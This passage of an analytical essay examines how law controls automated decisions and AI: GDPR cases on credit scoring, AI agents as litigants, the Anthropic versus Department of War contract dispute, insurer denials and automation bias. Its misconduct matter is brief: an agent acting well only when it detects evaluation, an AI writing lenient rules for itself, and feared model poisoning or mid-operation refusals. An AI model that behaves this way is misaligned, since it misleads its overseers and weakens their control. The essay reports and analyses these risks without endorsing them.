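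Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court reads this as a prohibition. Companies can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law with safeguards allows it or the person explicitly consents.

SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so the dispute was over whether it counted as a decision. The judges gave the word a broad meaning that could include calculating a probability. They also relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case that banks almost always refuse a loan when a consumer's score is too low. They held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

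Their main reason was that OQ would otherwise have a right to an explanation but no way to get it. Under the GDPR, whoever makes an automated decision must give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank decided, SCHUFA would have no such duty, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The bank still had the formal authority to lend, but the Court attached the duties to the company whose score effectively decided the loan. None of the other judges here has come as close to making real authority a legal test. A clerk's signature on the refusal would not help the bank or SCHUFA if the clerk always followed the score.

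The test leaves room for argument about how strongly a lender relies on a score. If bank staff overrule 3% of low scores, the score still determines the outcome in almost every case, but a court might well find otherwise if they overrule 30%. A credit bureau cannot easily know how often each of its customers overrules its scores. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that most customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own.

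In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Later that year the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

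Unlike Mobley, OQ did not need statistics on age groups or 15,000 other people, because Article 22 protects individuals. But OQ also gained less, since a right to an explanation and to human review does not establish that a score is wrong or unfair. The case was also slow. OQ complained to a regional data protection authority in October 2018, more than five years before the judgment, which the German court then had to apply. The same reasoning could apply to hiring tools, because the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

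### AI agents as defendants and litigants

In both cases the software was a tool, and people decided what to do in court. Kolt expects AI agents to change this by taking on three roles in the legal system: subjects of law, whose conduct complies with it or breaks it; consumers of law, which use contracts and courts to pursue their goals; and producers and enforcers of law.

His example of the first role is a founder who sets AI agents to work on a start-up and leaves them unsupervised. One copies data from websites, possibly against their terms. Another borrows from patents, and a third writes forecasts so optimistic that they may amount to fraud. A human employee who did these things could be personally liable, but with AI agents the plaintiff has to sue the founder, who may not have known what they were doing.

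Courts can cope with this as long as there is an identifiable person with money behind the agent. Otherwise, a court would have to sanction the agent itself, by having someone disable it, alter it or take its assets. Kolt doubts that such sanctions will be reliable, because developers have a commercial reason not to build them in, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. He compares an agent controlled this way to Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a working legal system also needs people who accept its rules as standards for their own conduct. Researchers working on law-following AI aim for something similar, but testing for it is hard because an agent may behave well only when it detects that it is being evaluated.

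As consumers of law, agents would negotiate licences, buy data and sue suppliers who failed to deliver. They can't be parties to a lawsuit today, but Kolt notes that several websites already let agents hire humans to act for them. An agent could help an applicant in Mobley's position by tracking every rejection, requesting the data behind it and drafting a complaint, all at almost no cost.

Even if agents made complaints easy to file, judges would still have to decide them. If the 15,000 people in the age group each filed a separate case, one judge resolving two every working day would need about 30 years. Defendants could also use agents to answer each filing with several more. Courts would have to find more judges, turn cases away or use AI to get through the work.

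### Courts that rely on AI

Kolt reports that several US federal judges openly use AI to research cases and to help formulate and draft opinions, and that others admitted using it only after someone pointed out fabricated material in their rulings. Judges have punished lawyers for the same mistake. Legislators also use AI. A Brazilian city passed an ordinance written with it in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use it to draft national laws.

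The effect of a judge using AI depends on which part of the work she hands over. If she uses it to find cases and then reads them herself, she saves time and loses little. If it drafts the reasoning and she signs, she is in the position of the minister with sixty letters, except that her signature decides whether other people's automated decisions were lawful. Scholars disagree about how well AI systems would judge cases. Kolt cites experiments that test them as judges, and a 2025 paper by Jonathan Choi that concludes off-the-shelf models are unreliable judges.

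Kolt worries more about damage to independence than about ordinary error. A few companies make the leading models, so agents that look separate may share the same tendencies and biases. Suppose an employer's screening tool, its lawyers' drafting assistant and the judge's research assistant all run on one model. If the model treats a gap in someone's employment history as a natural reason for rejection, it may do the same when it helps the judge decide whether that reason is a proxy for illness. An appeal court using the same assistant could repeat the mistake. A court could choose a different supplier from the one the parties use, but there are few suppliers.

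The circularity that troubles Kolt also creates a conflict of interest, since an AI that helps write the rules for AI might make them more lenient towards itself. As an early sign, he points to the document Anthropic uses to shape how its Claude models behave, which credits several Claude models as contributors. The parallel is loose, because the document is company policy rather than law and its human authors invited the contributions. His larger fear is that law would change too fast or become too complex for people to follow, and that they would lose the ability to take part in it.

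Courts have a protection against mistakes that most offices lack, because each side in a lawsuit has an incentive to look for errors in the ruling, the judge has to explain it, and the loser can usually appeal. These checks are good at catching a citation to an invented case, but less good at catching a plausible argument that a human judge would have found unconvincing. They also do nothing for a party who can't afford to appeal.

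One reply draws on the comparison with corporations, which also usually have more money and expertise than the judge. Mobley's case gives this reply some support. Workday argued that the plaintiffs should have to produce more evidence before others could join, because the two sides had already exchanged some. Lin refused, because a company could then raise the standard plaintiffs had to meet by negotiating for a longer exchange of evidence and withholding the important parts. She could see that without understanding the software better than Workday did. Judges have dealt with rich litigants for centuries, and much of court procedure exists to counter their tactics.

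Kolt accepts the comparison but warns that legal recognition also made corporations powerful enough to reshape the law in their own interest, and that AI agents with legal rights could do the same. The comparison becomes weaker still when the court itself depends on the technology. American judges have sometimes copied a winning party's proposed findings almost word for word, which the Supreme Court criticised in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* in 1985. But in those cases everyone knew who had written the draft, and the other side could object to it. A litigant may never learn that the judge and the opponent are using software built on the same model.

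## Contracts: Anthropic's terms and the US Department of War

A supplier can limit the use of an AI system before any harm occurs, because customers must accept its terms to get the product. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) disputed whether a supplier should be able to limit a military in this way. Anthropic had let the military use Claude, its large language model, for almost any purpose, with two exceptions. The department wanted both exceptions removed. When Anthropic refused, the government declared the company a risk to national security.

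Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on that declaration. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The terms the military first accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

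Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. By January 2026 the military's version was looser than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding to fire. Nobody in the Department of War had described either prohibition as a security risk.

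### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

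Such a clause leaves the law as the only limit. The department's lawyers first decide what is lawful, and outsiders can challenge those decisions only if they find out what the department is doing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the department that the law was not enough to limit surveillance, because lawmakers had written the existing rules before AI changed what was possible.

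Suppose an agency may lawfully buy the location records of a million people, and it has 50 analysts who can each study 100 people a day. They would need 200 working days to look at everyone once, so in practice they look only at people they already suspect. With a capable model, the agency might study all million in a few days, though no legislature had decided that it should. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons for a simpler reason, which was that he thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do.

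Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as a necessity instead of a risk and get it without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February.

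At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he allowed agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would prevent a company that caters for an army base from using Claude for its accounts.

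Officials prepared the justification afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk. The next day Hegseth signed a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 provision that lets the department exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. According to an appeal court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), he made a second determination the same day under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains in federal purchasing. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

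Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, two days after he had described Anthropic as a hostile company. He emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the contract could and could not do

Lin found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic handed over a finished model, it could not read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring software can't block anything. The department and its cloud providers tested any new version Anthropic trained, and it replaced the old one only when the department approved.

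If an analyst had broken the rule on mass surveillance, Anthropic would not have known unless somebody told it, and the work would probably have been classified. It could then have complained, sued or withheld the next model, but the analyst could have kept using the installed one. Anthropic therefore lacked information and time, two of the five conditions for institutional control. Its independence was also limited because the customer it was supposed to restrain was paying it.

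The prohibitions still had some value. A department lawyer asked to approve a surveillance programme would have had to point out that it breached a contract, and an employee who objected could have cited the clause. Hegseth and Michael evidently thought the wording mattered, since they fought hard to remove a rule that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

They described it as a veto, and Michael gave two reasons. He recalled that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. In his memorandum he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations beyond the usage policy, and offering exceptions loosens a rule. Still, a commander who needed an exception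 during an attack would have had to wait for the company's response.

Michael's other reason was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, which Michael took as questioning Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it. Still, the department was entitled to worry that a supplier might object to a use after an operation had begun.

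### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic had to sue twice. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that under the 2018 law, a company challenges its exclusion directly in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice. Anthropic challenged the older designation and the two social media orders in Lin's court in California.

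On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. The table compares the final rulings. The D.C. Circuit's reasons come from MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

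| | Judge Lin, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Measures reviewed | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the President's order and Hegseth's order | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Was there a supply-chain risk? | No. Congress meant covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had bargained openly | Yes. The department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in further use of Claude |
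| First Amendment (free speech) | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fifth Amendment (due process) | Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban, and no emergency excused this | Prompt notice, reasons and a chance to contest the exclusion were enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic wins on most of its claims | The designation stands |

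The courts differed partly over how a supplier can control a model. Lin concentrated on what happens after delivery. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, but the government dropped that claim once Anthropic's evidence showed that the company had no access. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the department tests every version and decides whether to install it.

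Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, considered what Anthropic could do before delivery. He wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Restrictions encoded in Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Lin's order describes one such refusal. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

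These findings are compatible. Anthropic had a formal right under the contract to forbid two uses, but no real authority over what soldiers typed into a delivered model. It did have considerable real authority over how the model would respond, through training, and that authority did not depend on the contract. Katsas was right that the usage policy was not the company's only means of influence.

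It is less clear that this made Anthropic a special danger. Every AI company shapes its models through training, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks would apply equally to a supplier that had agreed to any lawful use of its model. The department could say of Anthropic in particular that it had announced which uses it objected to, and might be more likely than others to train against them. That is a sensible reason to buy from another supplier, but whether it justifies a supply-chain designation depends on the statute. The 2018 law covers a risk from "any person", so it is broader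 than the older one, which requires "an adversary".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched even the broader law too far. She wrote that Congress had passed it to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that, under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk, but the passages MeriTalk quotes suggest the opposite. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

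### Punishment or procurement?

The judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The government pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the ban came only when the company rejected the contract term. The D.C. majority accepted this explanation.

Lin did not accept the department's stated reasons, and she had considerable evidence against them. The two prohibitions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials wrote the risk assessment only after Hegseth had announced its conclusion.

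Officials had also skipped the checks that Congress and the department required for such a decision. The 2010 provision requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is available and to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any. The department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, although he was negotiating against Anthropic over the contract and could hardly assess the company independently.

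Each explanation fits part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal of an essential term is enough to explain why the department would stop buying Claude for military systems. It doesn't explain why the President banned Claude from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth forbade contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic. The government's own lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order. Lin had those wider measures before her and the D.C. Circuit did not, so the two results are easier to reconcile than the courts' reasoning.

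The government told the D.C. Circuit in September that the designations were "distinct agency actions" and that Lin's ruling on one therefore did not affect the other, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In practice, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies may use it, and so may defence contractors in the rest of their business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary ruling had been on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

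The litigation took about six months, which was faster than Robodebt or Mobley's case, but the harm also came quickly. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about doing business with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The department's review of the designation was slower than the ban. On 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received a decision on reconsideration.

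### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a general, but none of them can dismiss the chief executive of a private company. If a contract bans "mass" surveillance, somebody has to decide whether the ban applies when officials searching for a bomber want the records of everyone who passed through a station. If the contract leaves that decision to the supplier, an unelected company decides a question of public policy. A commander with ten suppliers might have to check ten sets of prohibitions, and any supplier could rewrite its policy under new management.

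Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over the system's lawful uses. He agrees with her that invoking national security can't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief for the government on the D.C. Circuit docket. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges were among the many who supported Anthropic.

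Anthropic's case begins with Amodei's statement that his proposals came from what the company knew about how its models behave and fail. An engine maker can likewise tell an air force not to run an engine above a certain temperature without taking command of the air force. Amodei also publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier. A company that offers to leave can't veto a military operation, but it can make one harder to carry out if the customer has no replacement ready.

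This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. If a future Claude could identify targets more reliably than any soldier, the engineering objection to autonomous weapons would largely disappear. Amodei made a technical point about surveillance too, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, so it would presumably object even if the software worked perfectly. A company may also refuse to sell for moral reasons, but then it can't claim to be only reporting its product's limits.

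Both sides accept that the department may buy elsewhere, and Lin's ruling explicitly allows it, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have kept the two prohibitions in force. Congress could do that by statute. A statute would bind the department whatever it bought, and voters could remove the legislators who passed it. Enforcing a statute inside classified systems would also be difficult, but congressional committees and inspectors general can demand information that a software supplier has no power to demand.

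### How far the military depended on Claude

How quickly each agency dropped Claude is a rough guide to how much the agency needed it. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of the President's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One contractor moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. But the military got six months, and Hegseth stated as fact that Anthropic would keep supplying it during that time.

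Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the department was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep providing Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it. If Hegseth believed that a hostile company might sabotage his systems, leaving its product in them for half a year was reckless unless removing it at once would have been worse. That suggests the department lacked a ready fallback, at least for some of its work. Part of the delay may simply be due to the time the department needs to test and approve a replacement model and rebuild the tools that depend on Claude. Lin's order does not show that Claude did most of the work in any command, so calling this operational dominance would go too far.

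During those months the United States was at war with Iran, and people on both sides of the dispute had reasons to exaggerate or play down Claude's part in the war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using such tools and said that humans make the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could refer to any supplier's products. Lin's order confirms that Claude was in military systems when the ban began and that the department wanted to keep it for up to six months. This shows that Claude was available during the transition, but the order does not identify any operation that used it after 27 February.

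The removal deadline is also unclear. The President's six months ended on 27 August, the day Lin ruled, and the chief information officer's 180 days ended on 1 September. By then Lin's injunction had suspended the designation under the older law for five months, while the designation under the 2018 law had stayed in force. The Clearinghouse says the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the March notice, but the government argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin's order gives no figure for how much of Claude the department had removed, and the passing of the deadline doesn't establish that the military had stopped using it.

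In April Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials discussed collaborating on it. News reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The agency is part of the Department of War, whose head had declared Anthropic a danger weeks earlier.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he expected to replace it. He had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the department. The terms reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of misleading the public. He was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost the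 customer to OpenAI.

The value of a safety layer depends on who can switch it off. If OpenAI could block a military user's request, it would have more control than Anthropic ever had, and the department would face the risk it cited for excluding Claude, that software could fail in the middle of an operation. If the department can turn the layer off, the layer may catch individual users' mistakes but won't limit what the department decides to do.

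Under Hegseth's January memorandum, every company that sells AI to the department is supposed to accept "any lawful use". Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a contract binds only those who sign it, and this applies to suppliers as well. A company that insists on a prohibition can keep its own model out of a programme it considers dangerous, but the programme can still go ahead if a capable competitor accepts the department's terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only in their personal capacities.

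## Professional supervision: doctors and lawyers who sign off machine output

The Department of War could replace a supplier that refused its terms with one that accepted them. A health insurer has less freedom when its doctor refuses to sign a denial. Many US states let only a doctor reject a claim on medical grounds, and a replacement doctor would have the same duties. Legislators who want a person to control what a machine produces therefore often require a licensed professional to sign it.

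Doctors and lawyers are supposed to have both the ability and the motive to reject wrong machine output, but this helps only if they examine what they sign. Their long training helps them recognise a wrong answer. They have duties to their patients, or to their clients and the court, that an employer can't order them to set aside. A licensing authority can end their careers if they break those duties, and people they harm through carelessness can sue them for negligence.

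### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The insurer Cigna, which covers or administers plans for 18 million people, built a system called PXDX to process claims. A program flagged tests that did not fit the patient's diagnosis, and a Cigna doctor could then reject the claim without opening the patient's file. ProPublica reported in 2023, based on internal documents, that Cigna doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken at five minutes a claim.

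Cigna disputes this description. According to WHA (2023), a hospital association's newsletter, the company says that PXDX is a simple tool for matching billing codes, involves no AI and runs only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. However, the patient may still get the bill. If the codes alone don't settle a claim, somebody needed to read the file before denying it, and if they do, a doctor's name on the denial adds nothing.

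Few patients correct these mistakes by appealing. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. When Congress looked into PXDX, a letter from Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited figures from another part of Cigna's business, where about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, according to ProPublica. People probably appeal the denials that look most obviously wrong, so the error rate across all denials should be lower than 80%.

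The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns pressure on reviewers rather than the speed of their reviews. The company's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, the families of two deceased members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the public insurance for older Americans, sued the company, alleging that it used the tool to wrongly deny care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which said that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours either way.

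A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and makes no coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the suit has no merit. Optum's account and STAT's could both be accurate. An employee can make every decision herself and still arrive at the algorithm's number because her manager measures her against it. She would have information and perhaps time, but little independence.

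The court let part of the suit against UnitedHealth continue in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, at least in part (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May it reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. By August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence to the claim that members overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Nearly three years after the families sued, the court had not yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's care.

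### What the law now asks of the reviewing doctor

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer may not let AI, an algorithm or any other software tool, however simple, deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

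The federal agency that runs Medicare had given Medicare Advantage insurers similar guidance in February 2024, saying that they could use an algorithm to help make decisions but had to base each decision on the individual patient's condition. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

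A regulator could catch PXDX fairly easily under these laws, because a doctor cannot consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds and the insurer's own logs would show how long she took. A target like the one STAT described would be harder to catch, since a reviewer can read the whole file and still follow the algorithm to protect her job. To detect that, a regulator would have to know how often reviewers depart from the tool and what happens to those who do. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload.

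### How well doctors catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. It can affect even a conscientious doctor with plenty of time. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 457 US hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points.

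Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. When the model was biased, the images highlighted regions unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the small improvement over clinicians who saw no images could have been chance. Many laws on automated decisions are based on the assumption that an explanation lets the reviewer spot a bad answer, and this trial gives little support for that.

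Training doctors to use AI may not solve the problem either. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. One group got sound advice from a language model on six written cases, while the other got advice with planted errors in three of them. The second group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. The trial was small. Both experiments also used written cases, and doctors treating real patients might be more careful or more hurried.

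A reviewer also needs to keep the skill that reviewing requires. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

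That is six fewer patients in every hundred, but the study can't show that the AI caused the fall. Nobody randomised the doctors, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the clinics' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. Even with AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, lower than before the clinics introduced it, although in most trials such software helps doctors find more. Something besides lost skill may therefore have changed at these clinics. Three months would also be a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

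By contrast, a large Swedish trial called MASAI suggests that doctors and AI can work well together. Software scored the mammograms of about half of the roughly 106,000 women in the trial. One radiologist then read most of those scans, and two read the ones with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, against 1.76 in the comparison group, so the AI arrangement was at least no worse. It also cut the reading work by 44%. The trial did not test how well the radiologists read without the software afterwards. A clinic that reduced its staff by close to 44% would struggle to go back to double reading, however good the remaining radiologists were.

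When a supervised machine fails, people tend to blame the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the supervisor to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand. A doctor who reviews an insurer's claims is in a similar position if her employer sets the pace but her licence is at risk.

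### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have far less excuse than the pilots, because anyone can check in a minute or two whether a court case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side could not find the decisions, the lawyers submitted what purported to be the text. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges named on the fake opinions. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but the rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

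The case made headlines around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would make other lawyers more careful. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that hope naive, commenting on a database of the same name by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. The database had 129 cases when The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* appeared, more than 30 of them added in May 2025 alone. It had grown to 1,545 by 4 June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill, 2026). Charlotin added about five a day between those last two dates.

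Sanctions have therefore not stopped the problem, but the count doesn't show whether they have reduced it. Lawyers use AI much more than they did in 2023, so the share of filings with invented cases could be falling while the total rises. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. The party may be a person without a lawyer, who has no licence to lose. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be a better test of whether professional discipline works.

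The penalties are often small. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. He also granted part of the lawyer's motion. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and saves four hours on a brief gains $1,200 worth of time, which is more than a $1,000 fine even if he is caught every time. But Charlotin told AFP that such a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", which probably harms him more than the fine. The opponent and the court also lose time looking for cases that don't exist.

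Specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering help less than a lawyer might expect. They still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though newer versions may do better. The library also mentions a new court rule requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Lawyers already had a duty to verify both, so the rule mainly makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

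Invented citations should be among the easiest machine errors for a professional to catch. A lawyer can check them quickly, and the opposing side, which has every reason to look for mistakes, will read the brief. An insurer's doctor has the much harder task of judging whether a treatment was necessary, and usually nobody on the patient's side reads the file unless the patient appeals.

### Utah tries doing without the signature

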